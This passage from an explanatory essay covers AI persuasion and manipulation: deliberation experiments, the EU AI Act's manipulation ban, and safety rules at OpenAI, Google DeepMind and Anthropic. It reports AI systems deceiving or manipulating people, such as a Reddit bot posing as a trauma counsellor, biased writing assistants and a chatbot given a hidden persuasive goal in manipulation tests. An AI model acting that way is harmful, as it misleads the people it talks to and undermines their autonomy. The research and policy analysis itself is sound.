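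ArgumentBot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had a less balanced opportunity to contribute. In most versions, they also rated the discussion as less representative. In the charity experiment, by contrast, the AI facilitators made people feel more included. One possible reason is that those facilitators repeated and responded to what members had said, while ArgumentBot raised points that nobody in the group had made.

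AI can also summarise a long discussion for people about to join it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments on imitation social media sites. People who saw AI summaries wrote comments that were better and not consistently more hostile. But they engaged less with the discussions, and their comments resembled the summaries more closely. A summary may therefore influence what people discuss even if every sentence in it is accurate, much as the opinionated writing assistants influenced people who rejected their suggestions.

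Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, gave people help with writing instead. They placed 680 Americans in groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one tool:

| Tool | What it did | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answered members' questions | Members more willing to join discussions; comments seemed less informative |
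| Reply suggestions | Offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral | Members more willing to join discussions; they chose agreement more than twice as often as disagreement |
| Conversation starters | Suggested ways to begin a comment | More equal participation; comments seemed less informative |
| Feedback | Commented on members' drafts | Members revised political comments more than comments about pets |

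All four tools led people to write longer comments, and groups with a tool gave more "dislikes". No tool made people think better of the comments they read. Only about 25 groups got each tool, so comparisons between tools are less certain than the overall pattern.

The tools also made people suspicious of each other. Members of groups without AI thought about 14% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with a tool. Møller and colleagues also report that the conversation got worse after someone used AI in a thread, even among people who were not using it. A tool that helps one hesitant person speak can therefore make the discussion less attractive to everyone else.

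The AI in these experiments supplied words or ideas, whereas *Beyond argumentation* describes an AI that asks people to set out the arguments for their own position. The paper reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one of them, this approach moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation related to mental health more than ordinary reflective writing did. Moderate views aren't always better, but at least people were examining their own reasons.

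### Would people agree to take part?

People may not want an AI to run their discussion, however well it works. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people representative of German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as checking facts, summarising contributions or recruiting a balanced group, with three tasks randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

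They were less interested when an AI did the task and expected a worse discussion. The difference was smaller among people who thought AI was good for society and larger among those who worried about its risks.

This seems to conflict with the ArgumentBot experiments, but the two designs tested different things. Calling ArgumentBot an AI made no significant difference to how many arguments people used, although the study could have missed a modest effect.

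| | ArgumentBot | German survey |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Took part in a discussion | Read about possible discussions |
| Comparison | The same bot with and without an AI label | The same task done by an AI or by humans |
| Main measurement | Arguments people used | Interest in taking part |
| Who could stay away | Nobody in the results, since all had already joined | Anyone who disliked the idea |

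An AI label could put many people off joining without changing the behaviour of those who do join. Everyone in the survey also saw both AI and human versions, which probably made the difference more noticeable. ArgumentBot had a limited role, while some of the tasks in the survey would give an AI much more control.

If the survey is a good guide to behaviour, AI could change who takes part. Suppose that 40 people would join a human-run discussion and half of them distrust AI. If an AI ran it instead and half of the distrustful people did not join, distrustful people would make up a third of the group instead of half. The Habermas Machine gives participants equal votes, but this could not correct the imbalance because the people who stayed away would not vote.

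Reluctance might fade once people try such a discussion. The 2026 essay cites research by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. Participants in the charity experiment preferred having an AI. But all of these people had already agreed to take part. Researchers could learn more by sending real invitations that describe either an AI or a human moderator, chosen at random, and counting who turns up.

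### Citizens' assemblies

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks than mediation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were sorting and summarising what people had written, answering their questions and translating. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time it took to analyse comments from a public consultation in 2024. Similar tools could help a regulator such as the one in Southern California find each distinct argument among thousands of emails, though staff would still have to check that the software hadn't missed any.

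In the London borough of Camden, the think tank Demos and its partners are testing whether technology can involve more people in an assembly. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or someone close to them needed care. A randomly selected group of 41 then discussed the subject in three online sessions. Participants seemed to bond, but several wanted to see each other during the audio-only parts. The trial had no comparison group and these are the organisers' impressions, but they support the objection that something is missing when people exchange only text.

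A German assembly kept the discussion between people and used AI as a reference tool. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a meeting about democratic participation in a medium-sized town. Members could question a chatbot whose database contained the information experts had given them. Humans still did the mediator's work, but the chatbot could influence the discussion through the parts of the experts' evidence it mentioned first.

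In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku in Finland met on Zoom in 86 small groups, each with a trained human facilitator, to recommend rules for using AI in their studies. The researchers varied whether groups used AI to learn about the subject and whether they used it to combine their viewpoints (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*). This design lets them measure the effect of each use separately.

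Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that students rated their opportunity to express their opinions at 9.0 out of 10 and the facilitators' impartiality at 9.4. These averages combine groups that used AI in different ways, so they don't show whether AI helped. The researchers planned to publish a comparison of the groups later, but it does not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

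## Rules against manipulation in the EU and at AI companies

Most people who talk to a chatbot have nobody to ask what it does, unlike members of a citizens' assembly, who can ask the organisers about their AI. Chatbot users therefore depend on rules that bind the companies behind it. The broadest legal rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI. AI companies have also written rules for their own models.

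### What Article 5 bans

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
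4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal for the ban covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban can therefore also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, which might include persistent nagging by an AI.

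The EU rules can cover manipulation that nobody intended. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better ratings in training, which is the accident Dai worried about. A provider is less likely to be in breach if the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

According to the Commission, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect their behaviour to make an informed decision. Authorities normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation was tailored to them. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

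### Lawful persuasion

The Commission says that lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative merely because AI has personalised it.

The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion brings "benefits for both parties". This distinction fits a doctor and a patient, but it fits politics less well. A campaigner who asks a rich voter to accept higher taxes for the sake of poorer people is not manipulating the voter, even though the taxes would be against the voter's financial interests.

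The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

### What is in force in December 2026

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

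Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to identify themselves as AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of turnover. On the same day, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation.

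Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Neither ban changes the rule on manipulation.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a). In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a campaigner for strict enforcement predicted that the first three to six months of the Commission's new powers would set the tone for years. The absence of fines is weak evidence that companies are obeying the ban, because significant harm is hard to prove and the rule is still new.

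### Three test cases

The table applies the Commission's reading to three kinds of AI influence. Its entries are estimates of how an authority might decide, since there seem to be no rulings to go by.

| | Chatbot with true but one-sided facts | Biased writing assistant | Covert AI commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique? | Possibly, if the omissions mislead | Possibly | Probably, if it invents an identity |
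| Distorted decision? | Sometimes | Hard to show | Sometimes |
| Significant harm? | Possible with money or health, unlikely with opinions | Unlikely | Unlikely in ordinary debate |
| Probably banned? | Only in serious cases | No | Usually not |

Suppose a bank's chatbot truthfully tells a pensioner that a fund can gain 25% in a good year, but leaves out that it can lose 25% in a bad one. The Commission cites a consumer-law judgment that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. If the pensioner loses much of her savings, the chatbot could meet all four conditions.

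Suppose a chatbot instead uses equally selective facts to persuade her to support a carbon tax. It may mislead her just as much, but it is hard to identify a significant harm to her or anyone else. The ban therefore depends heavily on what the persuasion is about, and it does not cover most political argument. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it could apply to a milder version of the bank's chatbot, but it does not cover political opinions.

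The writing assistant that favoured standardised tests comes close to using a banned technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. This resembles biased scanning, one explanation for why the assistant changed writers' views. But a small shift in attitude isn't a decision, and it did the writers no obvious harm.

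The AI commenter that posed as a trauma counsellor on Reddit was plainly deceptive. Most of that experiment took place before the ban applied, and the Act exempts systems made and used only for scientific research. A company that did the same today would not be exempt, but a poster who changes their mind about pit bulls has probably not suffered the significant harm that the ban requires. The damage to the forum would also be hard to count as significant harm. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be significant in each case, and a small loss of trust for each of four million members does not meet that condition.

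The duty to identify a chatbot as AI fits this case better because it requires no proof of harm. However, the Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't cover purely personal, non-professional use, so most of them may not apply to someone who runs fake accounts as a hobby.

### When values change slowly

Suppose the person with the job offer talks to an AI companion every evening for two years. The companion shows a little more interest in stories about work than in stories about home. The person gradually comes to care more about getting ahead and less about their partner, takes the job and is pleased with the choice.

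This case is hard to fit into Article 5. The person understood the salary, the rents and the risk to the relationship, so the decision was informed. It was also a good decision by their present values, though they would have decided differently two years earlier. They report no harm. The partner might report harm, but a court cannot usually blame the end of a relationship on a chatbot. Nobody recorded the person's values at the start, so an authority could not establish that those values had changed.

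The rule covers some slow effects. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and leads to suicidal behaviour. It also mentions "value- and opinion-formation" when it explains subliminal techniques, but a change in values counts only if it leads to harmful behaviour. The Commission comes closest to treating a change in values as a concern in itself when it discusses how exploitative AI could help to shape children's values. Even there, the separate ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities applies only to significant harm.

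While the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed extending the ban on manipulating behaviour to include manipulating preferences. The wider ban could cover the companion. It would also require officials to decide which changes in preferences are manipulative, which means drawing a line between legitimate and illegitimate value change that Ammann and others are still trying to define.

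A narrower rule could restrict only the method, for example by forbidding companies to train a companion to change its users' values without telling them. An authority could check this from the company's training records, without judging whether the new values were better or worse. But the rule wouldn't apply if the companion's influence was an unintended result of training it on users' approval.

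### OpenAI's change of approach

AI companies can act before anyone is harmed, and they know more about their models than a regulator does. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and models that act on their own. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A model would be critical for persuasion if, much like Dai's argument generator, it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, which meant it was roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing. The company's rules allowed it to release only models rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

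In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. To be tracked under the new framework, a danger had to meet several criteria, including being severe and either sudden or irreversible. A slow change in what millions of people care about would fit those criteria badly unless it proved irreversible.

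The decision is easier to defend than it may look, because a single threshold suits biological weapons better than persuasion, which ranges from useful arguments to fraud. The British study also found that how people instruct and train a model matters a great deal. But a threshold commits a company to testing a model before release and holding it back if it scores too high, whereas investigations of misuse begin only after people have used the model.

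OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, tells models not to pursue their own agenda with users. It allows general persuasive writing about politics but forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. Similarly, EU law on political advertising allows advertisers to target people online only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. These rules protect privacy, but personal data added so little to persuasion in the British study that a campaign could obey both and keep nearly all of a chatbot's effect.

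### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations.

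Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets an alert level below the threshold. If a model reaches the alert level, staff assess how close it is to the threshold and plan a response. A model that passes the threshold needs safeguards, and the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to outsiders.

In making that judgment, Google DeepMind may consider what other companies' models can do. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, it can reason that releasing one more adds little risk. This is true of each release on its own, but if every company reasons this way, very persuasive models could become common without anyone deciding that they should.

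The threshold also covers only misuse by outsiders, so it would not apply if a company's own settings gave its assistant a political slant, as xAI's instructions did with Grok. When Google DeepMind added a lower tier of tracking for some risks in April 2026, it did not add one for manipulation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the manipulation threshold as "exploratory".

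### Testing for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for such manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either read a set of cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

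The cards and the chatbots all favoured one side, chosen in advance. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The other was told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as provoking guilt or fear. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way ended up on the favoured side.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
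|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the chatbots changed many more minds than the cards did, but telling the chatbots to manipulate made no detectable difference to how many people switched. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbots' replies contained a manipulative tactic when they were told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they had only a hidden goal.

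The instruction to manipulate clearly made a difference only on supplements. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not very helpful, especially the one with only a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its script on health.

People also took some actions that seemed real to them. After the investment chats, 60% to 62% staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% after the cards. After the policy chats, 39% to 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. The supplement chatbots had no detectable effect on what people did.

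People were less likely to change their minds when a chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. The tactics may not have caused these differences, because a chatbot might turn to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The tactics were also hard to identify. The AI that counted them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of difficult ones.

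These experiments test persuasion better than manipulation, because ordinary explanation could account for most of the difference between cards and chatbots. They do show that counting a model's manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how much it will influence people. A company that trained its model to avoid guilt trips would make it more decent, but perhaps not much less persuasive.

The studies also can't test for the significant harm that Article 5 requires, since causing it in an experiment would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues add that many small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society, which is hard to count under Article 5. The studies didn't measure values either. King says that Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test manipulation in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, which would come closer to measuring them.

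### Anthropic's principles for Claude

Anthropic's rules focus more on how its model should treat people than on what the model can do. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

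In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Of the rules described here, this guidance comes closest to addressing a gradual shift in a population's values.

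Anthropic's honesty principles don't stop Claude from writing persuasively for someone else. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, and Anthropic doesn't consider this dishonest, because the user and Claude both know that the essay isn't Claude's own opinion. People who read it later may not know that. Other rules against causing harm still apply, but the honesty principles mainly protect the person in the conversation, while Dai was worried about the audience.

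It is also easier to write principles than to train a model to follow them. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, in which Claude sometimes passed judgement on users' partners, took place before Anthropic published this version. Repeating the study on newer conversations would test whether Claude follows it.

### Bans on political campaigning

OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. In January 2024 it suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The chatbot told voters that it was an AI, but OpenAI still suspended the developer because the rule banned campaigning even when it involved no deception.

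That chatbot was public and easy to find, but ordinary office use is much harder to police. The Washington Post reported that candidates paid for OpenAI subscriptions in 2026, but a payment does not show that a campaign broke the rules. Staff might use ChatGPT to plan a rota, summarise a bill or write to voters, and only the last is clearly campaigning. OpenAI could find out by examining what campaigns type, though many people would object to a company reading a candidate's plans.

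In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its general ban on campaign and lobbying material, and it now mainly bans material that is deceptive, disrupts elections or targets particular voters. The narrower ban is easier to justify, because a town council candidate who wants help with a leaflet is not a threat to anyone. A broad ban also burdens honest campaigns most, because dishonest ones can hide what they are doing or switch to an open model, which no company can withdraw.

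### Does disclosure help?

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is the most popular remedy, because it restricts nobody's arguments. The EU has such a rule. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot do not break this law. Some US states also require campaigns to disclose their use of AI in text messages.

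Disclosure has been a poor defence against persuasion in experiments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved attitudes by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

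This fits the earlier experiments on moral advice, flattery and writing assistants, in which neither naming the AI nor warning people about its bias detectably reduced its influence. One explanation is that people judge an argument mostly by its content, which a label doesn't describe. Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do might help more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. But such a tool can only flag tactics it recognises, and leaving one fact out of a list of true ones is not an obvious tactic.

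Disclosure labels may have little effect on a person's own opinions, but they can help people judge more accurately what others think. A label can stop readers from mistaking ten automated comments for the views of ten neighbours, or an AI's made-up story for testimony. Labels do this only if operators comply, and those who run fake accounts have the most to lose by complying.

### The free-speech objection

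A broader ban on persuasive AI would be hard to reconcile with free speech. Persuasion is the main purpose of political speech, and people have a right to hear arguments as well as to make them. A person who writes badly may need software to make their case. A government that could ban speech for being too persuasive could use that power against its most effective critics. American courts are especially strict about limits on speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that lies do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false.

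The objection applies to compulsory labels too. A man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, and in 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law. It allowed labeled parody, but the judge found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen in his video. American courts have also long protected anonymous political leaflets, because people with unpopular opinions may need to hide who they are.

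Supporters of regulation can reply that many rules need not restrict anyone's opinions. A law can forbid an operator to pose as a thousand citizens, whatever views those citizens are made to express. It can require a small "AI" label without making the person behind it give their name, which preserves much of the value of anonymity. Courts already accept laws against fraud and false advertising, though those concern money and products more than politics.

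This reply is convincing for fake identities and hidden automation. It is weaker for a clearly labelled chatbot that says only true things but leaves some facts out, because a rule against that would have to specify which facts a fair argument includes. It is weakest for changes in values, because an official deciding which new moral views people had reached legitimately would face the same difficulty as Dai's AI filter.
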